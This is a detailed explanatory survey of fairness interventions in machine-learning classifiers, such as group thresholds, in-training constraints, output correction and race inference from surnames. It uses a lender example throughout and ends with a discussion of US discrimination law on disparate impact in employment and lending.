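If a developer knows each person's true chance of repaying, the stage of intervention need not matter. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* proves that all three stages can reach the most accurate classifier for a given limit on the gap. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, that classifier applies one threshold per group. Post-processing sets the thresholds directly. An in-training method can get the same decisions by weighting errors on repayers by 1 − t and errors on defaulters by t, where t is the threshold of the person's group. If the thresholds are 60% for A and 35% for B, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 in A and 0.65 and 0.35 in B, half those in the Λ = 120 row above. Pre-processing can copy and drop records in proportion to these weights.

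This also explains why reweighting can leave the lender's approval gap unchanged: nothing ties its weights to the thresholds that would equalize decisions.

In a simulation with 10,000 training records, the best possible accuracy under exact demographic parity was 72.7%, and all three routes reached 72.2%. When a gap of 10 points was allowed, the best possible accuracy was 73.6%, and the routes reached 73.5% or 73.6%. These conditions were favourable to all three routes because the best fair rule was linear and the researchers used a linear model.

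The same paper proves that each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last. For the lender, narrowing the approval gap from 30 points to 15 adds 12 errors, and closing the remaining 15 points adds another 18.

### Cruz and Hardt's test

Nobody knows the true chances in real data, so the theorems can't show which method works better in practice. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared the methods on five US census tasks, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, employment, and whether someone had moved house. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task with four racial groups and again with two. They also added a survey of medical care covering 49,075 people, for a total of 11 tasks on six datasets.

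They used gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each type of model without a fairness method and with every compatible method from a list of five. Two of these, learned fair representations and the correlation remover, were pre-processing methods. The other three worked during training: two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' method, and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting. This gave 20 combinations. With 50 random settings for each, they trained 1,000 models per task and 11,000 in all.

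They also corrected two errors that had made earlier comparisons unreliable. One was comparing methods that left different-sized gaps between groups. Suppose an in-training method gives the lender a classifier that makes 205 errors and has true and false positive rates that differ by up to 6 points between groups. Adjusting the lender's scores to satisfy equalized odds exactly gives 236 errors, which looks far worse. But if the adjustment may also leave a gap of up to 6 points, it gives only 212 errors.

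The other mistake was to compare methods that start from different models. The remaining difference of 7 errors may be due to the in-training method learning better scores, rather than to how each method handles fairness. Cruz and Hardt check this by "unprocessing" the in-training model, which means keeping its scores but choosing each group's threshold for accuracy alone. If that gives the lender 193 errors, compared with 200 for its original model, then the in-training model has better scores, and the lender can apply group thresholds to those instead.

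For each task, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and selected the most accurate one. They then set group thresholds on that model's scores, once for each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. Popular software could only enforce exact equalized odds, so they wrote a linear programme that allows a chosen margin. In one of their examples, a margin of 5 points made lotteries unnecessary.

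On every task, setting a separate threshold for each group on this one model matched or beat the accuracy of all 1,000 models at every size of gap, within statistical error. The pre-processing methods did worst. Learned fair representations could achieve small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

Fairness methods may still have helped. In the main census tests, the most accurate model always used gradient boosting, but on three of the five tasks it also used a fairness method. This was the correlation remover on two tasks and a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method on the third. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may have an advantage because they use much more computing time. Whatever the reason, a developer who wants the best scores might try a few of these methods, then unprocess the results.

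Some of the 11 tasks are weaker tests than others. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting whether people moved house or had a job had gaps below one point before any correction, so there was almost nothing to fix. The medical survey was the smallest dataset, so its results were imprecise. The study did not include adversarial training, and it covers only tabular data and gaps in error rates. Using the thresholds requires knowing each person's group at decision time.

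### Where training might still have an advantage

In theory, the case for constraints during training is clearest for simple models. A lender that has to use a short scorecard may get scores that omit the information a fair rule needs. *FairML* (2024), a paper on a software package, provides some evidence of this. It reports better results from combining in-training constraints with output correction than from output correction alone, for both logistic regression and support vector machines. Woodworth and colleagues would expect output correction to do poorly with support vector machines because these use hinge loss. A lender free to use a richer model can avoid much of the problem by learning better scores before correcting the outputs.

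It is less clear which stage works better for images and text. Cruz and Hardt think thresholds did well on census data partly because gradient boosting estimates the true probabilities closely there, which a neural network classifying photographs may not do. Zhang and colleagues developed both an in-training method and an output correction for problems with several categories, and proved that both approach the best possible trade-off, given enough data and accurate estimates. They tested both on celebrity photographs and tabular data, but compared each only with methods of the same kind, so their results don't show which stage works better on images.

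Developers who cannot retrain a large image model have an option between training and output correction. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes Fair-FLIP, which adjusts only the last layer of a detector of faked images. It measures how much each of the layer's inputs varies between demographic groups and changes the input's weight w to

w × (1 + α − σ)

where σ is that variation on a normalized scale and α is a setting. With α = 0.2, an input with σ = 0.7 keeps half its weight, and one with σ = 0.1 gains 10%. The calculation needs a small sample of images with known demographics. For language models that customers can reach only through a company's service, even the last layer is out of reach, and *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes output correction for them.

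Another argument for intervening during training is that a neural network's internal representation, which it builds from its inputs before making a prediction, may itself be biased. It may encode a person's group or describe one group less accurately than another. *FedFACT* (2025), which studies models that several organisations train together without pooling their data, notes that in-training methods can remove this bias but output correction cannot. It adds that in-training methods need more computation.

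How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the model. If a lender uses a network only to approve loans, a biased representation harms applicants through the scores it produces, which the lender can measure and correct. But correcting the scores can't restore information about one group that the network failed to keep. If other teams reuse the representation for new tasks, correcting the loan decisions doesn't correct the results of those tasks. Training a fairer representation may help, though Lechner and colleagues proved that it can't guarantee fairness in every later use.

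Some fairness conditions concern how a model reaches its decisions. Popoola and Sheppard want features to contribute equally to predictions in different groups. Setting separate thresholds for each group doesn't change those contributions, so a developer who accepts this condition has a reason to intervene during training, regardless of the error rates.

### Turning a training penalty into a correction

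Ordinary group thresholds also fail when the lender cannot see an applicant's group. In-training methods need group labels for the training data but can produce a model that works without them when making decisions. Wilms and Heitz used an in-training method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente to train a model on the Adult census data without sex as an input, then reconstructed the model's decisions. As the method narrowed the gap in positive predictions between the sexes, it in effect lowered the threshold for one sex and raised it for the other, though less sharply than explicit thresholds would. The model could do this because the other features revealed enough about sex.

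FRAPPÉ gives output correction the same ability. It leaves the original model alone and adds a correction that depends on a person's features:

new score = original score + T(x)

For yes-or-no outcomes, the addition applies to the log-odds, the logarithm of r/(1 − r). If T is 0.5 for an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying, the new score is 52%. Ţifrea and colleagues choose T to minimise

average difference between new and original scores + λ × fairness violation

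Any penalty from an in-training method can be used to measure the fairness violation. The first term does not use outcomes, so the developer can calculate it for people whose repayment is still unknown.

They prove that, for linear and logistic regression, this gives the same model as training with the penalty from the start. In linear regression, this is because the average squared error of any linear model equals the best linear model's error plus the average squared difference between their predictions. If the best model's error is 0.15 and the average squared difference between its predictions and a fairer model's is 0.02, the fairer model's error is 0.17. Minimizing the squared difference from the best model's predictions is therefore equivalent to minimizing the squared error.

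This is consistent with the examples in which correction fails, because those corrections could use only a person's group and the original output, while FRAPPÉ can also use the features. In the credit check example, a linear correction that used both group and the credit check could cancel the original model's weight on group and add weight to the check. The lender would then have a model with more than one ingredient, which defeats the purpose if the lender had to keep the model simple.

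The proof does not cover neural networks, but Ţifrea and colleagues included them in their experiments. They converted several in-training methods, including MinDiff and Agarwal and colleagues' method, into corrections and tested them on five datasets. A linear correction to a three-layer network gave about the same trade-offs between fairness and error as retraining the whole network. Corrections also worked on random forests, for which MinDiff is unsuitable because it requires gradient-based training. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reported a similar result for its own "fairness adjuster", which matched in-training methods almost exactly.

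FRAPPÉ did better than constraints imposed during training when few people's group labels were available. Ţifrea and colleagues kept the labels for only a fraction of the Adult training records. A full network could satisfy the penalty on those few people without becoming fairer to others. Stopping training early prevented this but made the predictions worse, and MinDiff then did little better than a crude method that replaced a random share of decisions with the favourable outcome. FRAPPÉ's correction, which was much less able to memorise the labelled records, achieved equally small gaps and stayed accurate. This was one experiment on one dataset, and all the FRAPPÉ tests used tabular data.

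FRAPPÉ is post-processing only in a loose sense. A bank that buys only scores from a credit bureau can set group thresholds, but to use FRAPPÉ it would also need each applicant's features and would have to train and maintain a second model.

### Combining stages

A developer can also intervene at more than one stage. For equalized odds, Woodworth and colleagues recommend training with an approximate constraint on half the data, then using the other half to correct any remaining gap between groups. The second step is useful because, according to their theory, a classifier that looks fair on its training sample will almost certainly have some gap in the wider population.

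Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, tested combinations of six methods, two from each stage, on COMPAS and on RisCanvi, a Spanish dataset on reoffending. They found that combinations reduced bias more reliably than single methods, but some interventions widened gaps. Two methods per stage allow 20 combinations, so a few could look better by chance. COMPAS is also a poor dataset for this comparison, and Cruz and Hardt left it out of their study because of errors in how it was collected and measured.

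Zhang and colleagues found less benefit from combining the two methods. On a Brazilian school exam dataset and on census income data, they trained a model until its gap fell below a set level and then corrected its outputs. The combination was slightly better in some cases, but its results usually fell between those of the two methods alone. Combining the methods can add little when both are already close to the best possible trade-off. It makes more sense when the model is restricted, as in the *FairML* tests, or when the training method leaves a gap that the developer has to close.

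### Cost and updating

In Cruz and Hardt's study, Agarwal and colleagues' method took 10 to 100 times as long as training an ordinary gradient boosting model, because it trains a new model in every round. FairGBM, another in-training method, added relatively little time. Setting group thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

FRAPPÉ falls in between. On the Adult data, MinDiff took 85.4 minutes to produce models for a range of values of λ, and the FRAPPÉ version took 11.7 minutes, including the time to train the original model. A method that targets demographic parity took 113.4 minutes, and its FRAPPÉ version took 14.8.

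The difference grows each time the developer changes the goal. If the lender allows a gap of 3 points instead of 5, or switches from demographic parity to equal opportunity, it can choose new thresholds using the scores it already has. With FRAPPÉ it retrains only the correction. With most in-training methods it has to retrain the whole model, perhaps several times, since Cruz and Hardt found that models trained under fairness constraints varied widely in how closely they met those constraints.

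## When group membership is missing, wrong or unavailable at decision time

A lender can apply group thresholds only if it knows each applicant's group, and often it doesn't. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race for loans other than mortgages, some applicants decline to answer, and the group labels in data bought from another company may be guesses.

### Three uses of group labels

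A lender may need group labels to measure a gap between groups, to fit a correction, and to apply that correction to each new person. Measuring the gap always requires labels for at least a sample of people. A lender with no labels can leave the sensitive attribute out of its model, but it can't find out how that affects the gap. Methods differ in whether they need labels to fit or apply a correction.

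| Method | Labels to fit it | Labels to decide about a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the sensitive attribute | No | No |
| Reweighting, resampling, relabelling | Yes | No |
| Most in-training constraints, FRAPPÉ | Yes | No |
| Disparate impact remover, correlation remover | Yes | Yes |
| Group thresholds, equalized-odds correction, recalibration by group | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute-blind thresholds | Yes | No |

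Attribute-blind thresholds replace each applicant's group with an estimate. The lender trains one model to predict repayment and another to predict group, both from the remaining features. Xian and Zhao show that the most accurate rule for demographic parity then approves a person if

r(x) > P(A | x) × t_A + P(B | x) × t_B

where r(x) is the chance of repayment and t_A and t_B are the group thresholds. Suppose these are 60% and 35%, and an applicant's address and work history suggest a 30% chance of belonging to A. The applicant's threshold is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 35, or 42.5%. With a score of 45% they get the loan.

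Equal opportunity covers only people who would repay, so the second model has to predict group and repayment together. Once the lender has both models, it can choose the thresholds using records that contain neither groups nor outcomes.

The group estimates have to be right on average, but they don't have to be close to 0% or 100%. Among people with the same score whom the model gives a 70% chance of belonging to B, 70% should belong to B. Xian and Zhao prove that demographic parity can hold exactly when the estimates are calibrated this way, even if the model can't identify which 70% belong to B. In their experiments, recalibrating the estimates often gave smaller gaps or better accuracy, though not on every dataset.

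### The cost of blindness

Averaging the thresholds weakens the correction. An applicant has a 93% chance of belonging to A at one of the lender's branches and a 14% chance at the other. With group thresholds 25 points apart, the average threshold is only 16 points higher for members of A than for members of B. The ratio of the two differences is 0.63, which is ρ², the share of the gap that remained when the lender deleted the group column.

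To restore the 25-point difference, the lender would have to set t_A and t_B about 40 points apart. If the correlation between branch and group were 0.3 instead of 0.79, the gap would have to be about 280 points. Thresholds that far apart no longer make sense for real groups, and an error of one percentage point in P(A | x) would move an applicant's threshold by 2.8 points.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, prove a general version of this for equal opportunity. When the system sees the group, the size of the necessary correction stays bounded, however small a gap the developer permits. When it doesn't, the correction can grow in inverse proportion to the permitted gap, and it multiplies any error in predicting the group. In the worst cases, no method that guarantees a very small gap can predict usefully. They also calculated the lowest possible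 error rates in a simulation:

| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Lowest error, group visible | Lowest error, group hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| 14 points | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| 8 points | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Group membership helped to predict the outcome in this simulation, so part of the difference between the columns would exist without any fairness limit. But tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 added 4.6 points of error when group membership was hidden and only 0.6 when it was visible.

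On the Adult census data, Hou and Zhang's method had an error rate of 15.1% with or without sex as an input, even with a limit of 4 points. Leaving out sex made little difference because other features in the data predict it well, and because tightening the limit hardly changed the error rate in either version.

Xian and Zhao found that models given group membership were generally more accurate and had larger gaps between groups before correction but, in most cases, smaller gaps afterward. In-training methods that work without group membership were sometimes more accurate than Xian and Zhao's blind correction, but they usually couldn't narrow the gaps as far.

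### Whether inferring the group is blindness

A lender that estimates each applicant's chance of belonging to B, and lowers the threshold accordingly, is still using group in the ordinary sense. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, extend this objection to every method that uses group in training but doesn't give it to the finished model as an input. If the other features fully determine group, a flexible enough model can reproduce every decision of any rule that uses group.

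If the features reveal group only partly, the model treats members of the same group differently for irrelevant reasons. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired purely on work experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men 11. They then trained a model to narrow the gap in hiring rates without seeing sex. The model favoured long hair, so some long-haired men gained jobs, while some short-haired women whom the original model would have hired lost them.

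The lender's branches have the same effect. Menon and Williamson's formula replaced the 50% threshold for everyone with about 57% at branch 1 and 41% at branch 2. A member of B who applies at branch 1 with a score of 53% therefore loses a loan because of a correction meant to help B. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an academic example. A blind correction can reach parity by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning, which leaves a woman who applies in machine learning worse off.

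Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given approval rate in each group, separate thresholds for each group are at least as accurate as a blind rule, which doesn't use group membership at decision time. Within each group, these thresholds never favor someone with a lower score over someone with a higher one. The developer can also set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision. Blind methods give developers a reason to collect features like hair length, which predict group membership but nothing else useful.

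A blind rule still differs from one that takes each applicant's group as an input. The lender needs group labels for the records it uses to fit the rule, but not for new applicants, and two applicants with identical records get the same decision. People who object to lenders asking every applicant about race therefore have a reason to prefer the blind rule, but people who object to race affecting the decision do not.

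### Inferring race from names and addresses

Auditors without labels face a similar problem, and in the US they often turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Meta has used a version of it for housing advertisements. The method combines census tables on the racial makeup of surnames and of neighbourhoods. For race r, surname s and neighbourhood n,

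P(r | s, n) = P(r | s) × P(n | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(n | r′)

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and the neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 white Americans and 4 in 100,000 Black Americans. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn, gives a real case: someone called Diaz in postcode 90403 has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white.

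The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. The assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near one another. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) addresses this by adding voter-file data on where people with each surname live. The census tables also have gaps. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

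Errors in the group labels can make a gap in approval rates look smaller or larger than it is. The lender approves 300 of 600 people in group A and 80 of 400 in group B. Suppose an auditor's group labels are wrong for 60 people in A and 40 in B. If the errors are random, each labelled group is a mix of the two real groups, so the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

Now suppose the errors depend on where people live. The 40 mislabelled members of B live in richer areas where most residents belong to A, and the lender approves 24 of them. The 60 mislabelled members of A live in poorer areas, and the lender approves 6. The labels partly reflect wealth, and the measured gap grows.

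| Labels | Approval rate, labelled A | Approval rate, labelled B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 10% wrong, at random | 48% | 24% | 24 |
| 10% wrong, related to wealth | 55% | 15% | 40 |

Studies of real lending data have found that proxies for race can overstate or understate racial gaps. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites two studies of mortgage lending in which BISG tended to overstate the gaps, and a study of loan approvals in which Greenwald and others found that proxies understated them. *STRATA* (2025) reports that the errors Greenwald and colleagues found in small-business lending distorted the measured gaps by up to 43%.

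Xin and colleagues matched the self-reported race of North Carolina voters with car insurance premiums in their postcodes. They show that when an auditor uses inferred race in a regression, each group's coefficient becomes a weighted mixture of the true group effects. This pulls the estimates towards the majority even when the labels are mostly right. But the labelling errors also varied with an area's racial makeup and wealth, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

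Xin and colleagues cite work by Chen and others showing that the measured gap is very sensitive to the probability threshold at which an auditor assigns someone to a group. They also cite a proof by Kallus and others that proxies alone generally can't establish the exact size of a gap, only a range.

An auditor can narrow the range by adding an assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other known characteristics. Its correction, BIRDiE, reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption would fail for an employer that rejected applicants because of their names.

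### Fitting a correction to wrong labels

A correction fitted to wrong labels can still help. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a lender that fits Hardt and colleagues' correction on records with some wrong labels but knows each new applicant's true group. They prove that neither gap, in true or false positive rates, can grow if two conditions hold:

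1. Among people with the same outcome and true group, the errors in the labels are unrelated to the model's decisions.
2. For each outcome, the share of A with a wrong label and the share of B with a wrong label add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, because it fails only if members of A are more likely than members of B to be labeled B.

Suppose the lender's records list the wrong group for a random 10% of applicants in each group. The gap in true positive rates then appears to be 21 points instead of 30. The lender keeps 75% of A's approvals, instead of the 65% it would keep with correct records, and approves about 4% of B's refused applicants.

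| | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30 points | 10 points | 200 |
| Correction fitted to labels that are 10% wrong | 8 | 2 | 253 |
| Correction fitted to correct labels | 0 | 0 | 271 |

Random errors in the group labels make the model look fairer than it is, so the correction leaves more of the gap between groups and usually adds fewer prediction errors. Awasthi and colleagues prove that correcting with these labels never produces more prediction errors than correcting with accurate ones when the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common and the group labels are equally unreliable in each. They found exceptions in other cases, mostly negligible.

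The first condition is harder to meet. If group labels are guessed from address, and address also influences the model's decisions, the labels can show a gap between groups where none exists. Correcting that apparent gap creates a real one. Awasthi and colleagues show that even a moderate violation of this condition can increase a gap.

Awasthi and colleagues think the condition is plausible if someone infers race from surname and the model predicts creditworthiness from income. BISG also uses the address, which is related to income, so its labels are a riskier basis for a correction. They advise against using the method if either condition is likely to fail.

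### Labels that stay private

People may be more willing to state their group if nobody can be sure that the answer is true. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, use randomized response, in which each person's answer is true with a known probability and otherwise names another group. For two groups, the probability of a true answer is

π = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

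where ε is the privacy setting of differential privacy, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1.1, about 75% of answers are true.

If the lender took these answers at face value, it would find 550 people in A with an approval rate of 44.5% and 450 in B with a rate of 30%, less than half the real gap. But it knows how often the answers are false, so it can work backwards:

true number in B = (reported number in B − 0.25 × 1,000) / 0.5 = (450 − 250) / 0.5 = 400

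Of the 380 approved people, 135 report B, so the same calculation gives (135 − 95) / 0.5 = 80 approved members of B. The lender recovers B's true approval rate of 20% without learning anyone's group.

Dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error in the counts, so reaching the same accuracy takes a larger sample. With ε = 0.1, only 52.5% of answers are true, so the divisor is 0.05 and the random error grows twentyfold.

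Using private answers to make decisions is riskier. Suppose the lender randomly changes some decisions until both reported groups have an approval rate of 38%. A quarter of each real group is treated as if it belonged to the other, so the real approval rates are 46% in A and 26% in B, and most of the gap remains.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that if a model ignores people's private answers about their group when it decides, and is exactly fair to the reported groups, it is also exactly fair to the real ones. If such a model is only approximately fair, the gap between reported groups understates the real gap. They therefore adapt the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues. The second step does use the private answers to correct the model's outputs, but it first estimates the real groups' error rates. They also show how to measure gaps when only some people have stated their group.

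Another option is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Mozannar and colleagues note that the finished model could still leak information about individuals.

### How many labelled cases a correction needs

Even perfect labels are of little use if there are too few of them. Woodworth and colleagues calculate how many records are enough to tell a classifier that satisfies equalized odds from one with a gap of at least α in true or false positive rates, with a probability of error below δ:

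n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P_min)

P_min is the share of all records in the rarest combination of group and outcome. For the lender, that combination is members of group B who repay, who make up 10% of records. To detect a gap of 10 points with 95% confidence, the lender needs 16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.1), or about 103,000 records.

This guarantee is cautious and holds for any data. An ordinary calculation using the lender's true positive rates suggests that about 4,700 records would be enough to measure that gap to within 5 points either way. Both figures depend on the rarest combination, so collecting more records on group A would help little. Under Woodworth and colleagues' formula, halving α requires four times as many records.

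Fitting the equalized-odds correction takes a number of examples of the same order, because it involves estimating only four numbers, however complex the model is. The guarantee for a constraint imposed during training requires more data as the model becomes more complex.

With small samples, a developer can aim for a smaller gap than the one permitted. Hou and Zhang did this in their simulation, which used 1,000 records to fit the correction, hid group membership and limited the gap to 8 points. In 95% of runs, their gap was at most 9 points, compared with 16 and 20 points for two methods that aimed for the limit itself. The safety margin raised the error rate to 31%, compared with 27% or 28% for the other methods.

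### Overlapping groups

Correcting for one attribute at a time can harm people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of applicants in four groups defined by race and sex. It first equalizes selection rates by race, raising white applicants' rates by 10 points and lowering Black applicants' rates by 10. It then equalizes them by sex, raising women's rates by 5 points and lowering men's by 5.

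| | Before | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 30% | 35% |
| White women | 50% | 65% |
| Black men | 80% | 65% |
| Black women | 40% | 35% |

The comparisons by race and by sex now both show 50% against 50%. But Black women's rate has fallen from 40% to 35%, because the high rate for Black men made Black applicants as a whole look favoured. With four groups of equal size, both comparisons come out equal whenever Black women have the same rate as white men and Black men have the same rate as white women, however far apart those two rates are.

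The alternative is intersectional fairness, which compares every combination of attributes. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, prefer it because it also controls the gaps for each attribute separately, while the reverse is not always true. They derive the most accurate rule for several fairness measures. For demographic parity, it approves a person if

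r(x) > c + Σ w_m × P(m | x) / P(m)

where c is the ordinary threshold, m runs over the combinations, P(m) is the share of people in combination m, and the weights w_m bring the rates close enough together. If the system sees the attributes, the rule becomes one threshold for each combination.

The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, each with its own weight and data requirement. If Black women who repay make up 1% of a lender's records, Woodworth and colleagues' formula requires about a million records. Xian and Zhao's correction can also cover every combination, but the number of constraints then grows exponentially with the number of attributes. To avoid handling every combination at once, they suggest adapting an in-training algorithm that repeatedly searches for the group with the worst violation,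 but they leave this to future work.

Yang and colleagues tested their rule on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, using sex and race separately and together. It usually balanced accuracy and fairness better than Xian and Zhao's correction or Agarwal and colleagues' in-training method, especially when the system had no access to the attributes. Hiding the attributes mattered more on COMPAS, probably because its smaller size gives worse estimates of group membership. Both attributes were binary in these tests, so the method had to handle only four combinations.

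## What the law allows

A lender or employer can break discrimination law by using a model that rejects one group far more often than another, or by correcting the model in a way that treats applicants differently because of their group. US lawyers call the first disparate impact and the second disparate treatment, and EU lawyers call them indirect and direct discrimination. The legal risk of a fairness method depends largely on whether it uses group membership to build the system or to decide about each person.

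### Disparate impact and the four-fifths convention

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court decided that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for its better jobs in North Carolina, where 34% of white men had one, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs satisfactorily.

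Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

Under a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines from 1978, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The lender's ratio of 0.4 would be well below this threshold if its borrowers were job applicants.

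A ratio on either side of 0.8 does not by itself settle whether an employer broke the law, because the guidelines also allow for statistical significance and small samples. An employer that hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women has a ratio of 0.7, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.9, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

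### The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores

The same 1991 law also limits how employers can close a gap. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service encouraged state job offices to convert scores on a general aptitude test into percentiles within each applicant's racial group, a practice that became known as race-norming. If a raw score of 300 was at the 70th percentile among Black applicants and the 45th among white applicants, the office would report 70 for a Black applicant who scored 300 and 45 for a white applicant with the same score.

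Congress made it unlawful for employers to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for", or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group thresholds are different cut-off scores, and recalibration by group adjusts scores. The disparate impact remover starts from a person's rank within their group, just as race-norming did. An employer that applied any of these methods to a test score would be doing almost exactly what the ban describes. It is less clear whether a model that scores résumés counts as an employment-related test.

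In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court limited when employers can discard test results because of racial disparities. In New Haven, Connecticut, 118 firefighters took promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw the results out. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

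The Court ruled that New Haven's ratios, though close to one half, were not enough on their own. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. But the Court said employers may consider how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, as long as they do so before giving it. Much of the later argument about algorithms depends on this distinction between what employers may do before a test and after it.

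People from majority groups can bring these claims on the same terms as anyone else. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that required them to provide extra evidence.

The restrictions are weaker for age. The 1991 ban does not mention age, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that federal age discrimination law does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. An employer that corrected the bias against older applicants in Sariola and colleagues' résumé data would therefore face less legal risk than one that corrected for racial bias in the same way.

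### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibited credit discrimination based on sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other characteristics in 1976. A lender generally cannot use these characteristics to decide who gets a loan, but the act allows a statistically sound scoring system to consider age if it does not count old age against an applicant. Section 1981, a separate statute, also prohibits race discrimination in private contracts, so changing the lending rules alone would not make it lawful to set different thresholds by race.

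For nearly fifty years, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". If a practice harmed one group, the lender could defend it by showing that it met a legitimate business need that means with a less disparate impact could not reasonably meet as well.

Mortgage lenders also face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015 in *Inclusive Communities*, but warned that remedies should use race-neutral means where possible because racial targets or quotas could raise constitutional problems. The US government relied on the same act in its settlement with Meta over housing advertisements.

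### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A president cannot repeal Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court, so workers and borrowers can still sue where a statute allows it. But the order changed what federal agencies investigate and how they interpret the law.

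The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the largest change in lending when it published a new version of Regulation B on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the effects test and adds a statement that the Act does not provide for it.

The CFPB bases its interpretation on the wording of ECOA. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act contain phrases about the effects of an action, such as "otherwise make unavailable", whereas ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. Consumer advocates replied that the Supreme Court used the same phrase to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, and that a 1976 Senate report stated that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also pointed out that the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing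 Act that has no language about effects. The CFPB answered that nearby provisions imply such claims, and that ECOA has nothing comparable.

The courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. A higher court vacated one of the first two judgments on other grounds. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether judges will accept the CFPB's reading.

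Lenders now also face a greater risk from some corrections. The new official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". For example, Menon and Williamson's attribute-blind rule set a lower threshold at the branch where most of group B applied. The lender would not need to know any applicant's race, but it would be using the branch as a proxy to help group B. A court that applied the commentary literally could treat this as disparate treatment.

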